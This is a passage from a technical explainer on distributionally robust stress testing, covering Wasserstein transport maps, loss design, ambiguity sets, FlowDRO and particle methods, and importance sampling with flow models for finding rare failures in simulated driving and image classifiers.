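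The protection weakens as γ grows. Suppose the loss rises twice as fast on the right as on the left. A scenario that starts slightly left of zero then does better by crossing to the right. At γ = 3, about 93% of scenarios go right, and at γ = 6 all but one in 740 do. An engineer who runs only the larger value could easily miss the failure on the left, so it is worth trying several values of γ, starting with the small ones.

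Such crossings also create a jump in the map, since two almost identical scenarios can have destinations far apart. Cheng and colleagues (2025) show that this can't happen while γ is below 1/ρ, where ρ is the largest upward curvature of the loss, because each scenario then has a single best destination. The loss 0.2x₁² has a curvature of 0.4, which gives the limit of 2.5 found above. For larger γ, they have to assume that each scenario has a single best destination.

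### Why "crash or no crash" is a poor loss

The loss could instead be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected loss equal to the failure rate. In the example, moving a scenario from x₁ to the boundary at 3 raises the loss by 1 but incurs a transport penalty of (3 − x₁)²/(2γ), so the move increases the objective if the distance is less than √(2γ), which is 2 when γ = 2. Scenarios with x₁ between 1 and 3 therefore move exactly to the boundary, and all the others stay where they are.

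Blanchet and Murthy prove more generally that the worst-case failure rate is the probability, under P, of the failure region enlarged by a certain distance in every direction. Here the enlarged region is x₁ ≥ 1, which has probability 0.159. This matches the earlier figure for γ = 2 only by coincidence. At γ = 3, the crash loss gives 0.291, while the loss x₁ gives 0.5.

The adversary's behavior depends heavily on the loss, as a third option illustrates. This loss is the amount by which x₁ exceeds 3, or zero if it does not. All the results below are for γ = 2.

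| Loss | Scenarios that move | Where they go | Failure rate | Average squared move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | All | 2 to the right | 0.159 | 4 |
| 1 for a crash, otherwise 0 | x₁ between 1 and 3 | Exactly to 3 | 0.159 | 0.38 |
| Excess of x₁ over 3 | x₁ above 2 | 2 to the right | 0.023 | 0.09 |

The crash loss reaches the same failure rate as x₁ with less than a tenth of the movement, because it doesn't move scenarios that stay harmless. The excess loss produces fewer failures, but all of them are at 4 or beyond, so it suits a tester who cares more about the severity of crashes than their number.

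In theory, then, the crash loss is the most efficient way to raise the failure rate. The trouble is finding the map. A program that uses gradients starts with every scenario in its original place and moves it in the direction

∇ℓ(θ, T(x)) − (T(x) − x)/γ.

At the start, T(x) = x and the second term is zero. The crash loss is flat on both sides of the boundary, so the first term is zero too, both for a scenario at 2.99 and for one at −3. As a result, no scenario moves, although 16% of them should end in a crash.

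The solution also puts 15.7% of the probability on the line x₁ = 3, where failures are as mild as possible. The map sends many starting points to the same destination, so it has no inverse, and an invertible flow model can only approximate it.

Testers therefore need a graded loss, such as the negative of the smallest gap between car and cyclist. Its gradient points towards a collision even when the current scenario is far from one. The failure threshold c still determines which of the resulting scenarios count as failures, but the search does not depend on it.

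A loss can be continuous and still give too little guidance. For a portfolio test, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the shortfall below a target return,

ℓ = (1/β) log(1 + e^(β × shortfall)),

with β = 4. The loss is close to zero well above the target and rises in a nearly straight line below it. This works well when ordinary returns lie near the target. In the example with failure at 3, however, the slope at x₁ = 0 would be about 0.000006, and a typical scenario would hardly move. With β = 1 the slope is 0.047. A gentler curve helps the search get started, but it also spends more effort on scenarios that never become dangerous.

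The gap has weaknesses. It ranks a bicycle that brushes past at walking pace as worse than a near miss at 60 km/h. It can also be flat, for instance when the closest approach happens at the start of the scenario, so the cyclist's later movements don't affect it. Testers can add terms for speed or time to collision, but each term changes which failures the map finds.

### Other ambiguity sets

The two main alternatives to the Wasserstein distance limit the adversary by constraining the moments of Q or Q's divergence from P.

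A *moment set* contains every distribution with given moments, such as a particular mean and variance. It needs little data, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, including implausible ones that ample data would rule out. In the example, the worst distribution of x₁ with mean 0 and variance 1 takes the value 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9. No real process would look like this distribution, which gives a failure rate of 10%, about 74 times the nominal rate. Gao and Kleywegt describe the same problem in a classic stock-ordering model, where planning for a two-point worst case led to decisions that did poorly under more likely conditions.

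A *divergence* compares how much probability P and Q give to the same scenario. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) under Q. An adversary limited in this way gives more weight to damaging scenarios without changing the scenarios themselves. If the penalty is the divergence divided by γ, the worst-case density is the density of P multiplied by e^(γℓ) and rescaled to integrate to 1.

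With the normal distribution and the loss x₁, reweighting gives the same answer as the transport map, a normal distribution with its mean shifted to γ. The two methods differ when P is a list of recorded scenarios. If 1,000 scenarios are drawn from this normal distribution, there is a 26% chance that none has x₁ ≥ 3. Reweighting a list with no failures cannot produce one, however large γ is. A transport map can still move the recorded scenarios over the boundary and create failures that nobody has observed.

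A flow model used as P narrows this difference, because it can in principle generate scenarios beyond the recorded range. Reweighting can then reach any failure to which the model gives nonzero probability. But the computer still has to sample a failure before increasing its weight, which takes a long time if failures are rare.

Some divergences do allow scenarios that P cannot produce. Rahimian and Mehrotra's review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), calls this "popping", and calls the opposite case, where a possible scenario is given no probability, "suppressing". Popping could add useful scenarios to a stress test, but these divergences ignore how far the new scenarios are from the ones P produces. If the limit is a total variation distance of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the most damaging scenario in the space. *Unifying Distributionally Robust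 Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) shows that when P is a list of recordings, the worst case for any such divergence needs only the recorded scenarios and those with the highest possible loss. At the junction, the highest-loss scenario might be a cyclist at 120 km/h, if the simulator allows that speed.

Gao and Kleywegt use photographs to show why the choice of distance matters. A poor camera has recorded an image with too little contrast, and other images are compared with it by their histograms of grey levels. The true image has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, while an image too dark to show much detail has a divergence of only 2.33, so any limit loose enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance (here the version with plain instead of squared distance) ranks the true image as closer, at 30.7 compared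 with 84.0 for the dark one, because it treats a shift to a slightly lighter grey as a small change.

Divergences are also limited for scenarios that unfold over time. Blanchet and Murthy give the example of a continuous-time model driven by random noise, such as a standard model of share prices. Every model within a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence of it has the same volatility, so a test based on this divergence cannot show what happens if the market becomes more volatile.

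These comparisons favour the Wasserstein distance for finding new failures, but it has drawbacks. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) warns that a Wasserstein limit alone can admit unrealistic distributions and lead to overcautious decisions, and adds conditions to exclude such distributions. The results also depend heavily on how the tester measures distance. A scenario at the junction mixes speeds, positions and sensor errors, and the formula treats one unit of each as equally easy to change. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation, or using the Mahalanobis distance, is a reasonable start.

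In the portfolio test, Cheng and colleagues divide the returns of all six funds by a single common scale. The adversary therefore incurs the same penalty for a 1% daily fall in a bond fund as in an emerging-market share fund, although such a fall is much rarer in bonds. The common scale keeps the funds' returns in proportion to one another, but it gives some odd scenarios a low penalty.

A tester can also use several limits together. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) works out worst-case probabilities for whole paths with a separate transport budget for each of several costs. At the junction, one budget could cover the cyclist's path and another the sensor errors, so the adversary could not use its whole budget on absurd sensor readings. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines ambiguity sets from different families,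 including Wasserstein, divergence and moment sets.

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* treats a divergence as a special case of transport. Each scenario carries a weight, and the adversary can change the scenario, the weight or both, with a penalty for each. If the penalty for changing the scenario is infinite, the adversary can only reweight, which is the divergence case. The penalties therefore determine how much the adversary moves scenarios and how much it reweights them.

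### Keeping the scenarios possible

A short move can still lead to an impossible scenario, such as negative demand or a power plant that runs above its capacity. Dai and colleagues use h(x) ≤ 0 to express the requirements that rule out such scenarios, and distinguish them from preferences about what a scenario should look like. The cleanest way to enforce these requirements is to allow each scenario to move only to destinations that satisfy them.

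Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure demand in two regions, relative to normal, and total demand is fixed. Any rise in x₁ then requires an equal fall in x₂. Raising x₁ by a costs (a² + a²)/(2γ) = a²/γ, and the best choice is a = γ/2. The map becomes

T(x) = x + (γ/2, −γ/2).

The constraint lowers the failure rate at γ = 2 from 0.159 to 0.023. Without it, most failures in the test would have come from demand that could not exist.

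Similarly, if a capacity limit keeps x₁ from exceeding 4, each scenario moves to x₁ + γ or to 4, whichever is smaller. This can leave many scenarios exactly at the limit, which may be realistic for a plant at full output but is less realistic for a cyclist's speed.

Some conservation laws hold without any constraint on the map. Dai and colleagues describe a factory that supplies a distribution centre. The scenario consists of demand, factory capacity and delivery times. The policy under test decides how much to make and ship, and the simulator updates the stock, so tomorrow's stock at the factory is today's plus production minus shipments. The adversary never sets the stock levels, so it cannot make goods vanish. The map only has to keep demand nonnegative, capacity within its range and delivery times in whole days.

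A map that moves scenarios smoothly might produce fractions where whole numbers are needed, such as a delivery time of 2.6 days or the loss of 1.4 power lines. For decisions such as routes and assignments, Dai and colleagues suggest a second program that repairs the map's output and logs every repair. Testers can do the same with scenarios, but they then need to rerun the simulation, since rounding 2.6 days down to 2 may remove the failure.

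Two softer ways of imposing constraints are risky when the generator is an adversary. One is to add a penalty for violations. With the loss x₁, a limit of 4, γ = 2 and a penalty of five times the squared excess, a scenario that starts at 3.5 ends up at 4.07. This violation is small, but the adversary will violate a constraint wherever doing so improves its objective, even after the penalty.

The other is to require that the constraints hold with high probability, which Dai and colleagues present as a standard formulation. An ordinary generator that breaks a rule in 1% of its scenarios does so more or less at random. An adversary breaks the rule where doing so raises the loss most, so if 1% of the stressed scenarios end in failure, all of those failures could come from impossible scenarios. Testers can guard against this by checking each failing scenario against the constraints before reporting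 it.

That check covers only the constraints somebody thought to write down. A generator trained on recordings rarely produces a cyclist riding through a parked van, because no recorded cyclist has done so. But a transport map will produce such a path if it is close to an ordinary one and leads to a collision, unless a constraint rules it out.

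## How is the worst-case map computed, and how well has it worked?

The worst-case map has a formula when the loss is as simple as x₁. But a driving system's loss comes from a simulation, so nobody can write down a formula for the map, and a computer has to search for it. The search can move scenarios one at a time, train a network that moves all of them, or do both together.

### Moving one scenario at a time

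Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, solve the problem separately for each recorded scenario x. As before, the best destination is the v that maximises

h(v) = ℓ(θ, v) − ‖v − x‖²/(2γ).

The computer starts at v = x and repeatedly takes a small step uphill,

v ← v + η[∇ℓ(θ, v) − (v − x)/γ],

where η is the step size. Sinha and colleagues wanted to train a robust model, so after each search they also adjust θ to reduce the loss at v. The search for v is therefore called the inner loop.

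With the loss 0.2x² and γ = 2, the best map multiplies x by 5. If η = 1, a scenario that starts at 1 moves to 1.4, then 1.76, then 2.08, and takes 42 steps to get within 1% of its destination. At γ = 0.5, the destination is only 1.25, and the scenario gets that close in six steps. Stopping the search early understates the danger. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps in their experiments, which in the γ = 2 example would reach 4.18 instead of 5.

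The search is reliable when γ is below the curvature limit 1/ρ. The penalty then bends h downwards everywhere, making it *strongly concave*, so each scenario has a single best destination. With a suitable step size, each step closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to that destination (10% in the γ = 2 example). The whole training procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

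Real systems often don't meet this condition. Many neural networks use ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst-case move for such networks is NP-hard in general. They recommend smooth units instead. Even with smooth units, h was strongly concave for 98% rather than all of the training images in a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they halved the penalty for moving, h lost this property for more than 10% of the images. They acknowledge that their method is a heuristic when the moves are large.

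If every search reaches its peak, the average loss at the moved points equals the worst expected loss for any distribution within the distance that the points moved. This result holds for the recorded scenarios. To extend it to the distribution they came from, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as the number of recordings grows, but they warn that this term may be too large for security-critical use.

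The inner loop produces a list of moved scenarios but no rule for moving new ones. Cheng and colleagues made this one of their main objections in 2025. If the system being tested stays fixed, though, the lack of a rule only means more computation, because the tester can run the same search from any new scenario.

Researchers still use inner loops. *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (2026), which is about random processes that carry one distribution to another, includes one that also adjusts the penalty γ. The loop moves a batch of samples until their steps become small, then raises γ if they have moved too far on average and lowers it if they have not moved far enough. This is one way to find the γ that matches a fixed distance δ.

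### Building the map from flow blocks

Xu and colleagues' method, FlowDRO, trains a flow model to move the recorded scenarios. Training adjusts the network that supplies the flow's velocity so that the moved scenarios cause as much harm as possible on average, after subtracting the penalty for moving them. The trained network can then move new scenarios.

A single large flow needs a lot of memory, so Xu and colleagues build the map in blocks. They train a small flow on the recorded scenarios, freeze it, and send every scenario through it. Then they train another small flow on the results and repeat the process. The finished map applies all the blocks in order. Xie and Cheng describe the same procedure for ordinary flow models, where it reduces the memory and computation needed for each block.

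Chaining blocks changes the problem slightly, because each block is penalized only for moving scenarios away from the previous block's output. With the loss 0.2x², three blocks at γ = 0.5 multiply x by 1.25³, or 1.95, whereas a single map at γ = 1.5 multiplies it by 2.5. The tester therefore has to measure the distance between the original scenarios and the final ones. If the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, the chained map also does slightly less damage than the best map that moves scenarios the same distance.

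The computing time grows in proportion to the number of scenarios. Each scenario needs 36 network evaluations per pass, with three blocks, three integration steps per block and four evaluations per step. By comparison, Xu and colleagues note that the standard linear program for a list of n scenarios has on the order of n² variables, or about 25 million for 5,000 scenarios.

The main experiment tested FlowDRO on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It compared FlowDRO with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes each image separately within a fixed limit. All the attacks changed the images by the same average squared distance.

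| Test images | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% | 2.03 |
| PGD, limit on Euclidean distance | 61.4% | 6.22 |
| PGD, limit on the largest single change | 41.6% | 10.51 |
| FlowDRO | 24.2% | 32.32 |

Some of this lead is expected, because an attack on the whole distribution can make small changes to images that are easy to misclassify and larger changes to the rest. Xu and colleagues prove that the best such attack is at least as damaging as the best attack with an equal limit for every image. FlowDRO also worked on a compressed code of 192 numbers per image, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the code from that of the flow.

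A more serious problem is that FlowDRO can change what an image shows. In the paper's MNIST examples, it turns a 0 into something that looks like an 8. The label is still 0, so a classifier that reads the new digit correctly is marked wrong. This may also explain some of the errors on CIFAR-10. A driving simulation would avoid this problem because the simulator recomputes whether the cars collide in each new scenario.

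In other tests on images of 0s and 8s, FlowDRO started from 200 or 500 examples and found more damaging distributions than the list-based method, at the same or a smaller distance. Xu and colleagues trained some classifiers against FlowDRO and others against the inner loop of Sinha and colleagues. The two kinds did about equally well under small PGD attacks, but those trained with FlowDRO made clearly fewer errors under larger ones. Xu and colleagues also used FlowDRO to disguise digits for privacy, and it hid them from a classifier better than random noise of the same average size did.

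### Moving particles and training a network together

Cheng and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. Their method moves individual scenarios, which they call particles, while training a network to reproduce the moves.

1. Draw n ordinary scenarios x₁, …, xₙ from P and place a particle vᵢ at each xᵢ.
2. Choose a batch of m particles.
3. Move each particle in the batch uphill: vᵢ ← vᵢ + η[∇ᵥℓ(θ, vᵢ) − (vᵢ − xᵢ)/γ].
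4. When training a robust system, also adjust it downhill, using the particles' positions from before step 3: θ ← θ − τ · (1/m) Σ ∇_θ ℓ(θ, vᵢ), where τ is another step size. In a stress test, skip this step.
5. Adjust a network T_φ, with weights φ, to reduce the average of ‖T_φ(xᵢ) − vᵢ‖² over the batch.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the gradients in steps 3 and 4 are close to zero.
7. Apply T_φ to new scenarios from P.

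Steps 3 and 4 together are an example of *gradient descent–ascent*. The particles do not have to reach their destinations before θ changes, so there is no inner loop. The network can also learn from the particles while they are still moving.

When θ is fixed, as in a stress test, step 3 is the same uphill step that Sinha and colleagues take. The particle method is then an inner-loop search with a network trained on its results. The tester gains the network, which can produce thousands of new stressed scenarios without further searches.

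This network also avoids some of FlowDRO's computation, because it is trained by ordinary regression on pairs (xᵢ, vᵢ), which doesn't require differentiating the loss through a flow. But regression blurs sharp changes. In the toy problem with the loss |x| and γ = 3, scenarios just left of zero move 3 to the left and those just right of zero move 3 to the right. A smooth network sends scenarios close to zero somewhere in between, where the loss is lower. A tester can correct this by taking a few more uphill steps from the network's output.

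In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe another way to store the moves. They wait until the particles have finished moving, draw a line from each xᵢ to its vᵢ, and fit a velocity field to these lines by flow matching. The tester can run the resulting flow model backwards to find the ordinary scenario behind a stressed one.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Cheng and colleagues show that gradient descent–ascent finds an *ε-stationary point* in O(ε⁻²) iterations. At such a point, the gradients are no larger than about ε, and small changes to θ or to the map bring almost no further improvement. Halving ε takes up to four times as many iterations.

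The theorem needs two main assumptions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most l₀ times the distance moved. And h must satisfy the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*: for some μ > 0 and every v,

½‖∇h(v)‖² ≥ μ(h* − h(v)),

where h* is the maximum of h. Under this condition, the slope can be close to zero only near the top. The hill may be irregular, but it has no lower peaks or plateaus where a particle could get stuck. Cheng and colleagues also assume that each scenario has one best destination.

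More precisely, the number of iterations is at most of order κ²l/ε², where l = l₀ + 1/γ and κ = l/μ. For the loss 0.2x², l₀ is 0.4 and μ is 1/γ − 0.4, so κ²l is 5.4 at γ = 0.5 and 73 at γ = 2. The bound is therefore about 13 times larger at γ = 2, where the moves are larger, even though the rate in ε is the same.

The theorem assumes that P is fully known and that averages over it are exact, so it does not cover errors from having only n scenarios or from the network's imperfect imitation. These assumptions also make it hard to compare with Sinha and colleagues' bound, which corresponds to about ε⁻⁴ iterations. Their bound looks slower, but it allows for the noise of using one random example at a time.

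For γ below 1/ρ, strong concavity guarantees the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and each particle moves toward its global worst case. When θ also changes, the system may still settle at a local solution. For larger γ, Cheng and colleagues have to assume the condition, and it can easily fail. With the loss 0.2x², for example, it fails from γ = 2.5 onwards because there is no longer a maximum. They describe their rate as valid for every γ but acknowledge that the method may find only a local solution when γ is large.

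In the earlier example with two failure regions, suppose the loss is 2x to the right of zero and −x to the left, with the corner at zero slightly rounded, and γ = 6. In the true worst case, nearly every scenario moves right. But a particle that starts at −1 follows the gradient left to −7, even though h is higher at 11. Half the particles end up on each side, and the average of h is 8.7 instead of 12.

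The local search underestimates the worst expected loss by more than a quarter, which matters most if the test finds no failures. For falsification, however, it does better here than the exact solution because it finds both kinds of failure. Also starting some particles away from their original scenarios would help reveal destinations that the gradient alone misses.

### Tests on regression and images

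Cheng and colleagues first compared their particle method with an inner loop on a small regression problem. They drew 200 points from a square and trained a model to predict a bump-shaped function of position, while an adversary moved the points to increase the prediction error. Both methods started from the same values and reached the same solution. At γ = 0.5, the particle method needed 751 gradient evaluations and the inner loop needed 1,078, with each evaluation covering all 200 points.

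The 30% saving is modest. The inner loop needed up to eight evaluations in the first round, but each later search started from the previous answer, and the average eventually fell to about one. The saving also comes from leaving each search unfinished while θ is changing, so it does not apply to a stress test with θ fixed.

The two larger experiments used image classifiers. For MNIST, Cheng and colleagues compressed 1,000 training images into codes of 32 numbers each and moved the codes. For CIFAR-10, they used 2,000 images and codes of 256 numbers. They trained for 20,000 batches in each experiment. The gradients and the network's matching error fell steadily, and on MNIST they also did so with batches as small as 100.

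They then applied the trained network to test images it had not seen. The digits and objects gradually changed to look like another class, and the classifier's prediction changed with them. To check the network, they compared the path of a test image with that of the most similar training image and judged by eye that the two were alike. This is decent evidence that the algorithm converges and that the network generalizes to new images. They did not compare the damage with FlowDRO's in either experiment, and both experiments have the same problem with labels, since an image that has turned into another digit keeps its original label.

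### From classifiers to systems that act

A driving system operates in a *closed loop*. It brakes, observes what a cyclist does next, and acts again, so a small change early in the scenario can alter everything that follows, whereas a test of an image classifier ends after one answer. Neither the experiments with FlowDRO and the particle method nor the two worked examples in the 2026 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, on power outages and an investment portfolio, include a closed loop. Dai and colleagues propose closed-loop tests for autonomous supply chains and cite the particle method as making the worst cases computable. No such test seems to have appeared by December 2026, although one could exist in a field that uses different terms.

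Sinha and colleagues ran an early closed-loop test of the inner-loop method. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. During training, an adversary moved the cart and pole into a slightly worse state after each push. They trained a second controller without the adversary, then changed the physics and counted how many steps each controller kept the pole up, to a maximum of 400.

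| Conditions | Ordinary controller | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large improvements, and the adversary had never encountered the altered physics. But the experiment tests how useful the adversary is for training, and Sinha and colleagues chose the difficult conditions by hand. The adversary's task was also easy because it used only the immediate reward, a simple formula based on the pole's angle, and did not have to account for how a nudge would affect the rest of the run.

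### When the loss comes from a simulator

The uphill step requires the gradient ∇ℓ. Standard software calculates it automatically for an image classifier, but the tester has to obtain it another way for a simulated crossing. The choice of how to do so largely determines whether the method requires too much computation to be practical.

If the simulator and the driving software are both differentiable, the computer can work through the whole run with the chain rule. Let sₜ be the state of the road at step t and aₜ the action the car takes, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, x). Then

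∂sₜ₊₁/∂x = (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂a/∂s) · ∂sₜ/∂x + ∂f/∂x.

The term in brackets includes the car's reaction. With backpropagation, computing the full gradient usually takes only a few times as long as the run, even if the scenario contains thousands of numbers.

But long runs can make this gradient useless. If each step enlarges a small difference by 5%, then 200 steps multiply it by about 17,000. A loss with such steep slopes usually has a large curvature too, so the range of γ with a guaranteed global solution becomes tiny. If each step instead shrinks the difference by 5%, almost nothing remains after 200 steps. The gradient also misses jumps caused by sudden decisions. Suppose the car brakes only when its confidence that it sees a cyclist exceeds a threshold. The gradient on either side of the threshold doesn't reflect the jump at the threshold, which may determine whether the car stops safely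 or collides.

A tester who can't differentiate the simulator can train a *surrogate*, a neural network that predicts the loss from the scenario, and use its gradient instead. Training requires an initial set of simulator runs, but the uphill steps then take almost no compute. The particles may move towards scenarios whose loss the surrogate overestimates. Testers can catch these errors by running the final scenarios in the real simulator and retraining the surrogate on the results. Failures whose loss the surrogate underestimates are much harder to notice, because the particles never move towards them.

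The remaining option is to estimate the gradient from the simulator's outputs alone. The simplest estimate changes one number at a time, up and down by a small amount b:

∂ℓ/∂vⱼ ≈ [ℓ(θ, v + b·eⱼ) − ℓ(θ, v − b·eⱼ)]/(2b),

where eⱼ is 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. With ten numbers in the scenario, each uphill step takes 20 runs per particle. For 200 particles and 751 steps, as in the regression problem, that comes to about three million runs. If the car fails once in a million crossings, plain random testing would find its first failure in a third of that, on average. The particle method becomes attractive only with a much smaller search. Twenty particles and 50 steps would take 20,000 runs, or a little over two days on one machine at ten seconds each.

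Changing all the numbers at once in a random direction u, drawn from a standard normal distribution, takes only two runs:

∇ℓ ≈ u · [ℓ(θ, v + b·u) − ℓ(θ, v − b·u)]/(2b).

A single estimate is very noisy, and more so when the scenario has many numbers, so the tester has to average several or take smaller steps. On average, though, the estimate equals the gradient of a blurred version of the loss, which is useful because blurring turns a sudden jump into a slope. With the crash-or-no-crash loss, a boundary at 3 and b = 1, the blurred slope is 0.24 at x₁ = 2, where the true gradient is zero. Further from the boundary, at x₁ = 0, it is only 0.004, so a graded loss is still preferable.

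These estimates are also less accurate when identical simulator runs give different results. Suppose each extra km/h brings the cyclist 4 cm closer to the car, and the tester compares runs half a km/h above and below the current speed. The true difference is 4 cm. If the gap varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the largest spread that Chance and colleagues recorded in a junction test without a collision, the error in the difference is about 10 cm. Comparing runs 5 km/h above and below gives a difference of 40 cm, about four times the error, but can miss a failure that occurs only within a narrow range of speeds.

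## How do flow models find rare failures and estimate how often they occur?

The failure rate under a transport map depends on γ, so it doesn't measure how often the car would hit the cyclist in ordinary traffic. Researchers also use flow models to learn the failure distribution, which is P restricted to the failure region. With a correction factor, such a flow can also give the failure probability p.

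### Tilting instead of moving

Instead of moving scenarios, *tilting* multiplies their density by a factor that grows with the loss, as an adversary with a Kullback–Leibler limit does. Here, though, the factor stops growing at the failure threshold c:

Q(x) = P(x) · e^(−β·max(c − ℓ(θ, x), 0)) / Z(β).

The constant Z(β) makes the density integrate to 1. At β = 0, Q equals P. As β grows, harmless scenarios become rarer and Q approaches the failure distribution. The factor is 1 for every failure, so failures keep the same proportions relative to one another as under P for every β.

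In the earlier example, x₁ is standard normal and the system fails at x₁ ≥ 3. Tilting raises the failure rate from 0.00135 to 20% at β = 3 and 69% at β = 10. In both cases, 2.3% of the failures lie above 4, the same share as under P. The transport map with γ = 3 produces failures half the time, but 32% of them lie above 4, so an engineer who looked only at these failures would greatly overestimate how common severe ones are.

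Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* that the uncapped version, with the factor e^(βℓ), has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from P among all distributions with at least a given average loss. In practice they replace the loss with a score from a neural network, because simulation is slow. They show that tilting by this score raises the failure rate exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for failures than for other scenarios.

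A moderate β also leaves a slope outside the failure region that a gradient-based search can follow. Delecki and colleagues get a similar effect in their pedestrian test by multiplying P by a narrow normal density in the distance to failure. They then explore the product with several random walks from different starting points, since a single walk can stay in one failure region and miss the others.

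Sampling from Q is hard because recorded scenarios may contain no failures to reweight. A flow can instead learn to generate scenarios from Q, but it needs examples or gradients that lead it towards the failures.

### Importance weights

Suppose a tester has some distribution Q that produces many failures. The failure probability is the integral of P over the failure region, and multiplying and dividing by Q gives

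p = ∫_F P(x) dx = ∫_F [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from Q, in which each failure counts as w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) and every other scenario counts as zero. To estimate it, the tester draws N scenarios from Q, runs them, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by N. This is *importance sampling*, and its average result is exactly p as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

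The method also works for the scenarios from an invertible transport map. By the change-of-variables formula, the weight of a stressed scenario T(x) is

w = P(T(x)) · |det ∂T/∂x| / P(x).

The determinant for the exact worst-case map depends on the second derivatives of the loss, which usually take too much computation to obtain through a simulator. With a flow model, the density of the output can be computed without them. The network in the particle method allows this only if the designer makes it invertible.

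In the example with x₁, the map adds γ to x₁ and the determinant is 1, so w(x) = e^(−γx₁ + γ²/2). At γ = 3, a failure at x₁ = 3 has weight 0.011 and one at x₁ = 4 has weight 0.00055. Half the stressed scenarios fail, and adding up the weights of those failures and dividing by the total number of stressed scenarios gives, on average, the correct failure rate of 0.00135.

The relative variance of the estimate is

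(1/N) · (E[w² for failures, 0 otherwise]/p² − 1),

where the expectation is again over Q. It is zero if Q is the failure distribution, since every weight then equals p. In the example the expectation has a formula, e^(γ²) times the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 3 + γ. This gives the number of runs needed for a relative standard error of 10%.

| Shift γ | Runs that fail | Runs needed |
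|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.13% | 74,000 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 4,600 |
| 3 | 50% | 340 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 27,000 |
| 8 | practically all | 65 million |

The best shift puts the scenarios around the edge of the failure region, where most real failures would occur. At γ = 8, a typical scenario is near 8 and has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴. A scenario near 3 has a weight of about 3,000 but almost never appears, so a test of 1,000 runs would usually give an estimate hundreds of times too low. The tester might not notice, because every run ends in a failure and the sample is missing the few large weights that would reveal the problem.

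Q can also miss some failures entirely. In the toy problem with failures above 5 and below −5, the transport map for the loss |x| moves every scenario outwards by γ, so at γ = 6 none land between −6 and 6. All the stressed scenarios fail, but the weighted estimate converges to 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ instead of the true 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, because 99.7% of the real failures lie between 5 and 6 or between −6 and −5. If Q is a normal distribution centred on 5, it can in theory produce failures below −5, but only about once in 10²³ draws. In any practical test, the estimate would be half the true probability, with a small measured error.

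Small errors in Q compound when a scenario has many variables. If Q is off by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 100 variables that have no effect on the loss, the average squared weight rises by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100.

One protection is to draw some of the scenarios, say 10%, from P itself. The mixed density is then at least a tenth of P everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. The tester needs at most about ten times as many runs as with plain sampling, however bad Q is. At γ = 8, this would reduce the 65 million runs to at most 740,000.

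### Training a flow on risky scenarios

An early use of flows for this purpose came from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*. They fitted a flow to simulated scenarios by maximum likelihood, but gave more weight to the risky and realistic ones. If g is the flow's density, r the risk and q a second flow trained on recorded traffic, the training maximises the average of

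[r(x) + αq(x)] · log g(x),

where α sets the importance of realism. With scenarios drawn uniformly and a sufficiently flexible flow, the best g is proportional to the weight r + αq.

Sampling scenarios uniformly wastes many simulator runs, so Ding and colleagues added an adaptive sampler. It adjusts scenarios to increase r(x) − ωg(x), where ω is another constant, using a gradient estimated from random perturbations. Once the flow has learned one kind of collision, g is high for those scenarios, and the second term pushes the sampler toward others.

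They tested the method in CARLA with a car that follows a fixed route through a junction. Four numbers set the starting position and velocity of a cyclist, who then rides at a constant speed. The recorded traffic came from drone footage of German junctions. After about 3,000 simulator runs of training, 100% of the generated scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 35% of those from human-designed rules and 9% of those chosen uniformly at random. Grid search with 100 values per variable would take 100 million runs.

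The comparison with grid search overstates the method's advantage. Uniform sampling finds a collision about once in 11 runs, so collisions in this test are not rare. The same flow trained on uniform samples is a fairer comparison. It also reached 100% but took about 100,000 runs. The run counts are rough because Ding and colleagues judged by eye when the samples had settled.

The most useful result of these experiments may be that a high collision rate shows very little about how many different failures a generator has found. After only 1,000 runs, two reinforcement-learning generators reached collision rates of 97% and 98%, and a version of the flow method with a gradient-based random walk reached 100%, but all three concentrated on one kind of collision. One of the reinforcement-learning generators used a mixture of normal distributions that could have represented several kinds, but a single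 component still dominated.

Ding and colleagues also used the generated scenarios to compare six driving agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents performed almost the same on uniformly sampled risky scenarios but differed clearly on the generated ones, where a model-based agent had the fewest collisions.

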